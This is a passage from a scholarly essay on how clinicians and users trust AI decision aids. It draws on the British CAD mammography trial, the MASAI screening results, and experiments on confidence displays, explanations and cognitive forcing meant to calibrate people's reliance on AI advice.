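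An ethnomethodologist can accept part of this, since trust in Garfinkel's sense is present wherever colleagues understand what the others are doing. But this kind of trust cannot explain why one clinic follows the software's marks more often than another, because both clinics have it.

Fieldworkers can look for evidence that distinguishes trust from other reasons for using software. When the software fails, staff who had been counting on it will be surprised and want to know what went wrong, while those who used it only under pressure may say "typical" and carry on without it. Fieldworkers can also watch how colleagues respond when someone double-checks a result. If the colleagues find this odd and ask what is worrying her, they normally take the software's results as settled. If they say they would check too if they had the time, they probably skip checks because they are short-staffed rather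 than because they trust the software.

This reply works only if something goes wrong while the fieldworker is there, which may take months with a reliable system. Nielsen and colleagues dealt with this by selecting episodes of negotiation, adjustment and breakdown for analysis. Such episodes reveal people's expectations, but they are unusual by definition. Much of the fieldwork on medical AI also takes place before routine use, as at Duke and in Denmark, and people may behave differently when trying out a new program than after using it for five years. The practice-based account relies heavily on people who have used a system for so long that they no longer think about it, and these studies contain very little evidence about them.

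### What would have happened otherwise

Fieldwork seldom shows what would have happened under different conditions. The Duke team held many meetings, but studying one hospital can't show whether the nurses would have ignored Sepsis Watch without them. An experiment would test this by assigning meetings to some wards but not others.

Ethnographers can reply that a single case is sometimes enough to reveal a cause. If a nurse dismisses an alert and says "I've already taken his bloods", the observer needs no control group to understand why she dismissed it. This argument is convincing for a single alert, but less so for a general claim, such as the claim that nurses trust a tool more if they are involved early, because many other things happen in a hospital over the same two years.

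The interviews in England before and after the tool's arrival can show changes in what staff say, though some changes may have had other causes. That study was part of a trial that allows a better comparison. The trial randomly assigned working days to have the queue reordered by the tool or left as usual, and staff could see the tool's output on both kinds of day. A fieldworker who watched both could find out whether reordering the queue changes how staff discuss and check an X-ray, with the same people, software and building. Observation can therefore be combined with random assignment, although this design would show the effect of the reordering and not of the tool as a whole.

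Findings from one workplace are also hard to generalise. Fifteen hours in two departments cannot establish how American hospitals respond to AI. Ethnographers usually make a more limited claim, that a problem they found in one place will arise elsewhere for the same reasons. Some findings clearly meet this standard. Any hospital that installs a program like Apollo will have to decide who should notice its output, whatever the staff think of it. Other findings need more cases to support them. The Danish clinicians, the English radiology staff and the radiotherapy professionals all wanted people to keep the final judgement, and agreement across three different tools is better evidence than any one of these studies.

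Even this agreement may partly reflect who took part. In the English study, the lead investigator at each site passed the invitation on to staff involved in introducing the tool, who then suggested others. Radiologists who wanted nothing to do with the tool, or who would happily have let it report X-rays on its own, may have been less likely to come forward. Another drawback of long fieldwork is that systems change while researchers are writing. When Nielsen and colleagues published their study in June 2026, their first observations were about seven years old.

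## One mammography aid studied by experiment and by fieldwork

Experimenters and fieldworkers seldom study the same system, so when their findings differ, it is hard to know whether the method or the system explains the difference. One breast screening tool is an exception. In the early 2000s, researchers tested it in a British trial while ethnographers watched mammogram readers use it. A group at City University in London then reanalysed the trial and ran its own experiments. The City group and the ethnographers belonged to the same research collaboration and jointly wrote *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005).

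### Marks meant to draw attention

R2 ImageChecker was an early computer-aided detection (CAD) tool. It analysed a digitised mammogram and placed marks, called prompts, on areas that might show cancer. A reader first looked at the films as usual, then checked the prompts to see whether she had overlooked anything. The designers meant the prompts only to help her notice features, and left her to decide what each feature was. The device's label carried a warning that a missing prompt should not discourage users from following up something they had found.

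In early evaluations, the tool marked about 90 per cent of cancers but also placed an average of about two prompts on each case. Few women screened have cancer, so nearly all prompts in ordinary use would be false.

Researchers at University College London ran the trial with hospitals and screening centres in England. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) explain in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that it aimed to find out whether less qualified staff, especially radiographers, could replace a radiologist as second reader with the tool's help. Procter and colleagues instead describe the tool as a prototype designed to replace the first reader.

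Fifty readers took part: 30 consultant radiologists, 15 trained radiographers and 5 breast clinicians. Each read the same 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the tool and once without, at least a week apart. The organisers randomised which came first. Readers could recall the woman, not recall her, or choose one of two answers in between, "discuss but probably recall" and "discuss but probably no recall". Discussion is a step in ordinary screening, but the trial left it out because the organisers asked everyone to decide as if they were the only reader.

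On average, the tool did not significantly change sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recalled) or specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall).

### Opposite effects in one average

A tool with an average effect near zero may still help with some cases and harm others. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this tool did so in *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on their work. They measured the difficulty of each case by the share of readers who got it wrong. The tool tended to make easy cancers easier to recall and difficult cancers harder to recall.

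An invented example shows how such effects can cancel out. Suppose that, of 60 cancers, 40 are easy to detect and 20 are difficult. Without the tool, readers recall 80 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the difficult ones, or 32 + 8 = 40 cancers. With it, they recall 85 and 30 per cent, or 34 + 6 = 40. The same tool would raise the number recalled from 44 to 45.5 in a clinic with 50 easy cancers and 10 difficult ones, but lower it from 36 to 34.5 in a clinic with 30 of each. The average effect in a trial therefore depends partly on which cases the organisers chose.

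The tool did worse on difficult cancers, where readers most needed help, because its errors resembled their own. It tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled anyway and to miss those they would have missed.

The effect also depended on the reader's skill. Less sensitive readers found more of the easy cancers with the tool and had little to lose on difficult ones, which they seldom found either way. The most sensitive readers gained little on easy cancers and found fewer of the difficult ones when they used the tool. Alberdi and his co-authors cite a similar finding from research on spelling and grammar checkers, in which errors that the software failed to flag harmed skilled writers more than unskilled ones.

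These patterns come from exploratory analyses made after the trial had found no average effect. Readers' recall decisions with and without the tool differed about 28 per cent of the time, but experts often change their minds when they see the same case twice. Chance may explain part of the pattern by reader skill, because readers who do unusually well in one session tend to do less well in another. It is a poorer explanation of the pattern by case difficulty, because it should have made the cases that looked hardest without the tool look slightly easier with it, but they looked harder.

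The City group later examined what readers had marked within each image. Counting recalls alone credits a reader who overlooked a tumour but recalled the woman because of a harmless spot. In 5,839 of the readers' reports on 59 of the cancer cases, about 13.5 per cent of recalls were of this kind, whether or not readers had used the tool. Readers were more likely to examine a cancer and to judge it malignant if the tool had marked it. If the tool had not marked it, they were less likely to notice it or to judge it malignant than when they read without the tool. False prompts also made harmless features look more suspicious, and this effect was larger than the benefit of correct prompts.

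### Cancers the tool had missed

The tool had missed only about 16 of the trial's cancers, too few to show how such failures affect readers. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases for a follow-up, including 30 cancers. The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong areas on 11 and nothing on the other 9.

Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read these cases with the tool. Nobody told them that it would miss far more cancers than before. They recalled only 52 per cent of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison with unaided reading, but this result surprised them, so they asked 19 different readers to read the cases without the tool to find out whether the cases were just very hard. These readers recalled 68 per cent.

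After six experienced readers reviewed the cancers, the researchers concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. The results for the other 24 were as follows.

| What the tool had done | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the tool | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 9 | 55% | 67% |
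| Marked nothing | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All | 24 | 61% | 73% |

The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they designed the second study in response to the first. Formal qualifications probably don't explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with only 6 of the 19 without it. But the readers without the tool may have been more willing to recall women in general. They also recalled more of the cancers that the tool had marked correctly, and slightly more healthy women, although neither difference was statistically significant. If the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers reflects a difference between the groups, the missing prompts could explain only about 12 points of the 21-point gap on unmarked cancers. The figures for unmarked cancers also come from only five cases.

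Another study avoided the problem of different readers. Alberdi and colleagues report that Taplin and others had 19 radiologists read the same 341 mammograms both with and without CAD. With CAD, the radiologists identified more of the visible cancers it marked and fewer of those it didn't. This makes it much more likely that missing prompts cause errors, but it doesn't show how often they do so in a clinic, where cancers are far rarer than in any of these experiments.

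### What readers did with a prompt

*'Repairing' the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003) presents the fieldwork from the trial, which found that readers had to work out what each prompt meant because the tool gave no reasons. Returning to this material, Procter and colleagues say that readers could not take prompts at face value and had to explain why they ignored or acted on one. One reader dismissed a whole row of prompts because "they're all on innocent things". Another recognised a mark near the edge of the film as something the computer often did, and put it down to a flaw in the image.

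Remarks like the second show that readers built up a history of the tool's typical mistakes, which Procter and colleagues call a "biography". It helped them deal with new prompts, but it was partial and probably inaccurate, because they based it on the prompts they happened to have seen and did not know in detail how the tool worked. When reading the mammogram itself, by contrast, they could draw on their knowledge of X-rays and breast anatomy.

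The fieldworkers also found that readers used prompts to decide what a feature was. One reader said of a woman with dense breasts, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but decided that, having seen it, she would probably recall the woman. Others treated the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. The tool's designers had intended neither use. Alberdi and colleagues cite an earlier study of similar aids, Hartswood and Procter's *Computer-Aided Mammography* (2000), as evidence that readers sometimes use them for diagnosis.

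The fieldwork helped the experimenters interpret their own results. They knew that readers recalled fewer cancers when the tool left them unmarked, but this could happen in two ways. A reader might see no prompts and stop searching too early, or she might find a doubtful patch, see that the tool hadn't marked it, and feel reassured. Automation bias is usually explained by the first, and the fieldwork gave the experimenters direct evidence that the second also happens. Their later study of the readers' reports supported this, finding that readers treated many features as more suspicious when the tool marked them, even features they had also considered when reading without it.

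The fieldworkers could not have discovered the size of the effect. Someone watching a reader pass an unmarked image can't tell whether the reader would have recalled the woman without the tool, and neither can the reader. The fieldworkers also could not have seen that the most skilled readers' performance suffered most, because this shows only when many people read the same cases with and without the tool. The experimenters could see from recall decisions that prompts had an effect, but not that a prompt gave readers extra work or how readers reasoned about it.

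Hartswood and colleagues go further and argue that traditional clinical trials do not capture the social and collaborative side of medical work. The two "discuss" answers, given in a trial without discussion, are a good example. A second reader might have caught some of the missed cancers, or might have missed them too because she saw the same blank printout. But the objection partly applies to their own study. They observed readers taking part in the trial, so they could not show how a clinic's staff would use the tool after working with it together for several years.

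### Whether the readers trusted it too much

Psychologists often call errors like these complacency, meaning that the reader trusts the tool too much and stops looking carefully. Alberdi and colleagues used the word in 2004, but their later chapter reports an objection from Neville Moray, who helped found the experimental study of trust in automation. Moray argues that "complacency" implies the operators are at fault, when the problem often lies in the automation.

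A calculation with invented but plausible figures supports him. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and that the tool marks the cancer in 9 of them but also puts at least one false prompt on the images of 690 of the 990 healthy women. Of the 699 women with prompts, 9 have cancer, or 1.3 per cent, hardly more than the 1 per cent among all the women. Of the 301 without prompts, only 1 has cancer, or 0.3 per cent. Because there are so many false prompts, a blank image is better evidence than a marked one, and it is reasonable for a reader to give it some weight.

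A reader makes a mistake if she gives a missing prompt the same weight in every case. The tool tended to miss the cancers that readers also missed, so a missing prompt was weaker evidence about difficult features, where a reader would most like reassurance. In Lee and See's terms, the problem is the resolution and specificity of her trust more than its overall level. If she trusted the tool less in every case, she might also ignore correct prompts.

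The readers in the follow-up had learned in the trial how often the tool missed cancers, and the experimenters then gave them cases on which it missed two thirds of the cancers. Ten of the 20 readers later answered questions about the tool's performance. Four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its prompts had been more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. These readers overestimated the tool on the new cases. But their trust may have been well calibrated to the old ones, and nobody had told them of the change, so "complacent" is a harsh word for them.

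Alberdi and colleagues also suggest explanations that don't involve excessive trust in the tool. False prompts take time to dismiss, so a reader may have less attention left for the rest of the image. She may also become less cautious before she sees any prompts. Unaided, she would recall a doubtful case to be safe. If she knows that prompts are coming, she may provisionally decide not to recall, and keep to that decision when the tool marks nothing. The tool has then changed the outcome even though she obeyed its label by never dropping a finding because a prompt was missing. The experiments do not show how common each of these processes was. They also compared readers' decisions, not their opinions of the tool, so they cannot show that the readers who trusted it most were the ones who missed unmarked cancers.

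The readers' comments suggest that a single rating of trust would have been hard to interpret. A reader might dismiss many of the tool's prompts as harmless and still feel reassured when it gave none. A middling score would not show that her trust depended on whether the tool had prompted her.

On the practice-based account, the errors came from how the tool had become part of the work of reading mammograms, rather than from too much trust. Readers had to find a reason to disregard a prompt, but they did not have to explain passing over an unmarked area. They had developed ways of dealing with false prompts but had no comparable routine for questioning a missing one. This explains well why errors over unmarked cancers would go unnoticed, but it does not explain why some readers made more of them than others. Explaining that still requires looking at differences between individuals, such as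 skill.

### Who reads the image now

Later research on tools of this generation gave mixed results. According to Cancer Research UK's *The CADET trial* (2008), a British study of old mammograms found that one doctor with CAD detected cancers as effectively as two doctors. The researchers worried that doctors in such a study might recall more women "just in case" than they would under the pressure of real screening. Alberdi and colleagues describe a large study of ordinary practice, covering over 200,000 patients at 43 centres, in which doctors with CAD found hardly any more cancers but ordered more recalls and biopsies. Procter and colleagues say that the tool they studied was never adopted, partly because it could not explain its prompts. Its many false prompts would have been enough reason not to adopt it, though the lack of explanations may also have contributed.

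Newer software is more accurate, but wrong advice still misleads people in the laboratory. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which a simulated AI misled experienced mammogram readers by making wrong suggestions. The City group's readers, by contrast, did worst when the tool marked nothing. Neither finding shows whether a screening programme would do better or worse with AI, because that depends on how often the software is wrong and on who else looks at the image.

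The best evidence on this question is the final analysis of the Swedish MASAI trial by Gommers and colleagues. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. Chance could explain this difference, but the trial did show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, which is what it was designed to test.

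AI support also found more cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. Together these figures account for the trial's rise in sensitivity, since

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 per cent and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0 per cent,

which is the published 73.8 per cent apart from rounding. Most of the rise comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening, not from the 0.2 fewer that appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may have come to light a round or more early, and others might never have caused harm. The panel thinks that the benefit is genuine because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

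MASAI's protocol raises a question about trust that the CAD trial did not, because the score determined how many people read each image. A missing prompt in the CAD trial could reassure a reader, but a score below 10 in MASAI also meant that the image had a single reader, with no colleague who might correct her. Her attitude could still matter, since she might look less carefully at an image with a low score, or more carefully because nobody else would check it.

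The City group's warning about shared errors still applies to such a rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of an AI model on past mammograms. Version 1.7, which MASAI also used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening and 45.0 per cent of the interval cancers. The newer version gave that score to 93.5 per cent and 44.5 per cent respectively. The update therefore helped with the cancers that readers were already finding but not with those they had missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these interval cancers would have gone to a single reader, though some were probably not visible when the images were taken.

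Other protocols protect readers from a misleading score by hiding it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, so a low score could not reassure them. If the AI's score was above a set level, the image went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. The study found this superior to conventional reading. But this arrangement still needs two readers, and many programmes want AI so that they can manage with fewer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries find double reading hard to sustain because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

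NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced in November 2026 that the health service had begun inviting women to a trial, apparently EDITH, that will test whether most images need only one specialist. Recruitment started in Cambridge. Hundreds of thousands of women will take part, so researchers could also look for opposite effects like those hidden in the CAD trial's average. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across women of different ages and breast densities, according to the medical information service epocrates. But the City group found that the CAD tool's effect also depended on who was reading the images, which matters more when only one person reads them.

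## Designing the loop to correct the user's trust

When a clinic has only one person read a mammogram, much depends on whether she trusts the software about that image. A designer who treats trust as an attitude will try to match her trust to what the software can do in each case. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) list confidence scores, explanations, warning signals and statements of uncertainty among the methods researchers have tried. They also describe early evidence that a better-informed attitude may not change behaviour. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

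### Rescued and spoiled decisions

A user whose trust fits the system should accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Let a be the share of answers that the AI gets right, r the share of those right answers that the user accepts, and c the share of wrong answers that she replaces with right ones. The share of final decisions that are right is then

ar + (1 − a)c.

She improves on the AI alone only if

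(1 − a)c > a(1 − r),

which means that she rescues more decisions than she spoils.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured all these quantities. They gave 80 people ten reasoning questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that 60 per cent of ChatGPT-5's answers were right. They randomly split the participants into four groups of 20, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

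| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the last group did better than the AI, which was right 60 per cent of the time. Its members corrected the AI's mistakes in 19 per cent of all decisions and changed its right answers to wrong ones in 6.5 per cent. If they had done both at the same rates with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would have corrected 2.4 per cent of all decisions and spoiled 10.3 per cent, leaving 87.1 per cent right. Users therefore have to accept more of a better system's answers to avoid making its results worse.

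### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display is meant to help the user decide which answers to check. With one, the radiologist who knew only her software's average accuracy could follow the software on easy cases and overrule it on hard ones. This works only if the displayed confidence is calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the answers shown with 80 per cent confidence are right.

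Probabilities did not help with the LSAT questions. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. People working alone solved 24.6 per cent. Those who saw an AI's answers, which were again right 60 per cent of the time, solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, depending on what else they saw. Nearly all of the gain came from seeing the answer. The group shown probabilities did best, but chance could explain its lead over the other groups with AI.

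In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested displays on many more people, 5,151 American adults. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Many screenshots included a label, percentage or phrase expressing high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those with low confidence 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were the same two figures, so the display influenced people's judgement about as much as the truth did. The type of display also had a small effect on trust, but this disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants had no decision to make, so the experiment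 does not show how far they would have relied on the chatbot.

Interviews with eight other people suggest why such displays have weak effects. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

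A confidence display can also do harm if it is wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, a 2024 experimental study, found that when the displayed confidence was too low, people made less use of good advice and their accuracy improved less. Language models make errors in displayed confidence more likely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) concludes that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own, based on a comparison with their confidence in the same answers presented as the user's. A designer who simply asks a model how sure it is and displays the reply may mislead users.

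### Putting doubt into words

Chatbots can also express doubt in ordinary language, for example by starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models of the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which could lead people to rely on wrong answers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned internally to its answers, which participants could not see. People who read the model's usual explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers also had the models begin their explanations by expressing low, medium or high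 confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This experiment is among the clearest evidence that designers can correct trust case by case, because it measured what people believed about each answer. But the correction depends on the model's internal probabilities being reasonably accurate, and on the exact wording. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's reliance and trust were highly sensitive to how a model's uncertainty was phrased. Expressions of doubt can also get lost when a model rewrites a text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this problem by asking people which of two versions of a scientific finding sounds more certain.

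### Explaining the answer

An explanation should let the user see whether the answer follows from good reasons. But in much of the earlier research, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people often judge an explanation by its fluency instead of thinking it through.

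One experiment tested how explanations and links to sources affect people's agreement with a language model's answers to difficult factual questions. Each of 308 people answered eight questions, and the model gave wrong answers to half of them. Adding only an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent, and with wrong ones from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. Adding only sources raised agreement with right answers to 73.4 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2 per cent. Designers want both of these changes, but people given only sources were still right just 52.6 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

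People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Contradictions can therefore help users notice that something is wrong, and a designer who makes explanations consistent without making the answers more accurate may remove this warning.

The LSAT result is more encouraging. The language model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones, perhaps because they could check a verbal argument against the question. The same kind of explanation did not help with the visual puzzles, where people corrected only 16.2 per cent of wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve similar puzzles in stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after people saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after they saw an explanation, but their confidence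 rose only after the explanation.

It is also unclear whether the LSAT explanations worked by changing trust. Participants who saw the language model's explanations rated their trust at 4.45 out of 5, against 4.00 for those shown probabilities and 3.80 for those shown expert explanations. These differences were not statistically significant, although final accuracy differed by up to 25 percentage points. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference in trust. But the explanations may have helped people solve the question regardless of how much they trusted the AI.

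### Making the user think first

Designers can also slow the user down, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. A system can require the user to decide before it shows its answer, make her wait, or ask her why the answer might be wrong. In earlier experiments, such steps reduced over-reliance, but users often found the most effective ones frustrating. The effect may also depend on the setting, since *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing may have made automation bias worse.

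In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two LSAT questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone first answered alone, then received advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be good or bad. One group's advice left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. They resisted bad advice more often than a control group, but they took much longer, and on the jars they sometimes ignored good advice too. Highlighting uncertain words also reduced reliance on bad LSAT advice, but it didn't clearly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

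A plain reminder to verify the advice was the only intervention that improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0 to 46.1 per cent after people received the advice. It would have reached 62.1 per cent if they had chosen correctly whenever they and the AI disagreed.

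Because everyone decided before seeing the advice, this experiment can't show whether deciding first helps. In the staged puzzles, each additional point of initial confidence on a five-point scale went with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to a differing AI answer. Deciding first may therefore protect a confident radiologist from a wrong mark but also make her less likely to accept a right one.

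### After a mistake

One visible mistake can lower a user's trust in a system more than it should. In the screenshot experiment, people shown some form of confidence display lowered their trust by an average of 1.42 points out of five when they learned that the answer was wrong, and raised it by 0.45 when they learned that it was right. A single answer is weak evidence of a chatbot's overall accuracy, so some of this drop may have been excessive.

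Trust repair means trying to restore trust after such a mistake. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used messages in which a delivery robot that had made a mistake either explained that a smudge on its cameras had confused it, apologised and promised that the mistake would not happen again, or denied any mistake. For a designer who wants accurate trust, the important difference is how much users learn from each message. A user who knows about the smudge can check whether the cameras are clean, but an apology doesn't help her predict the next error.

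*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments with robots and reports that apologies in which the robot accepts blame can work better than denials, but that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as mistakes accumulate. A broken promise reduces trust more sharply than simpler repairs do. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared chatbots' apologies after a user had pointed out an error. People generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong, but they disagreed about what was suitable when a chatbot had made something up. The study measured preferences and had no condition without an apology, so it cannot show that apologising restores trust. If an apology does restore trust but the chatbot keeps making the same mistakes, people's trust matches its reliability less well than it did before the apology.

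### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared the performance of people working with AI to that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), although it did much better than people alone (g = 0.64).

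The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance (g = −0.54). In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, people were 55 per cent accurate, and the two together were 69 per cent accurate. In an experiment with the same design but pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, people scored 81, and the two together scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to follow the AI. But in the British CAD trial, the most sensitive mammogram readers lost the most on difficult cancers, so this isn't always true.

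Neither explanations nor displays of confidence, which some designers hope will correct users' trust, made a significant difference to the combined results. The finding may partly reflect older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar loss in experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, as was dividing the work between person and AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the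 researchers checked only small samples, so the new estimates may contain undetected errors.

Whether a loss of this kind matters depends on the alternatives. If a country does not allow software to recall or clear women by itself, a screening service needs to know whether radiologists do better with the software than without it. The finding matters more where an organisation could let the AI decide alone but keeps a human reviewer because it expects her to catch the AI's mistakes.

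### Learning where the system fails

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reply that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answers as they went along.

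In studies that gave explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). In studies that gave both, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48. This fits the idea that people must learn from experience which explanations to believe. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues say experiments are needed to settle the question.

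Designers can also teach users about a system's errors. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and others, who reported that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance with it in a dynamic control task. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an older military study in which people who knew a combat identification aid's reliability trusted and relied on it more than people who did not. Training can therefore correct too little trust as well as too much.

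Users learn slowly from experience alone when errors are rare. A radiologist might read 5,000 examinations a year, 30 of which show cancer, with software that misses one cancer in ten. She would encounter about three of its misses a year. If an update doubled the miss rate, she would encounter about six, but the increase could easily be due to luck, and she might not learn of some misses until interval cancers appeared. Defenders of training can answer that a clinic could collect the software's misses from all its readers' cases and show her 30 in an afternoon. The clinic would also have to tell her how rare such misses are, or she might come to distrust software that is usually right.

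### Moving targets and busy reviewers

Training and displays both require someone to know how accurate the system is, which can change with each version and task. Newer models have since replaced those used in the 2024 experiment on uncertainty wording, and a user who had learned how far to trust the old ones would have to learn again. No single accuracy figure covers a general chatbot's answers on houseplants, physics and drug doses. The defenders' best reply is that organisations can retest a system on their own cases after every update and tell users what has changed. That seems practical for software that does one job in a clinic, but much less so for a chatbot that people ask about anything.

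Even a reviewer who knows which answers to check may not have time to check them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question, against 1.08 for those who had sources but didn't open any. They were also right more often (60.1 per cent of the time, against 49.2), though people who chose to check may have been more careful anyway. A reviewer who must approve 50 answers an hour has 1.2 minutes for each, so she might approve answers she knows she should check. She may also lack the authority to act, as when a radiologist rightly doubts a low score but the clinic's rules don't let her ask for a second reading.

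Lee and See's model already allows for a lack of time, and its defenders can add that accurate trust helps a busy reviewer choose which answers to check first. Designers can go further and use the system's confidence to decide which cases she handles. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions in the visual puzzles would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever its best option was well ahead of its second, and the person's answer had counted otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation reused those people's answers, so the rule needs a test with new participants. It would also take many decisions away from the user, and a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy would then do most harm if it were held by whoever sets the threshold.

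## Designing the loop as an accountable arrangement

The manager who decides which AI scores send a mammogram to only one radiologist has more influence over a clinic's mistakes than any single radiologist. She may never look at an image, so nothing on a radiologist's screen will correct her mistakes. A designer who treats trust as a practice therefore designs the arrangement around the radiologist: who checks what, who is accountable for it, what the clinic records, and how people can contest a decision.

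A radiologist may rightly doubt a low score from the software but have no authority to ask for a second reading. Better information about the software won't help her, because her doubt is already sound. The designer could let her send the image to a colleague with a note explaining her doubt, and require the manager to respond when many such notes concern the same kind of image.

### A record that the whole clinic can search

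Mammogram readers in the British CAD trial relied partly on their own patchy memories of the tool's mistakes to interpret its prompts. Procter and colleagues propose a shared "system biography" as a better guide. It would record the cases an AI system has classified, the true diagnosis of each once known, and how staff used the system's output and justified their decisions.

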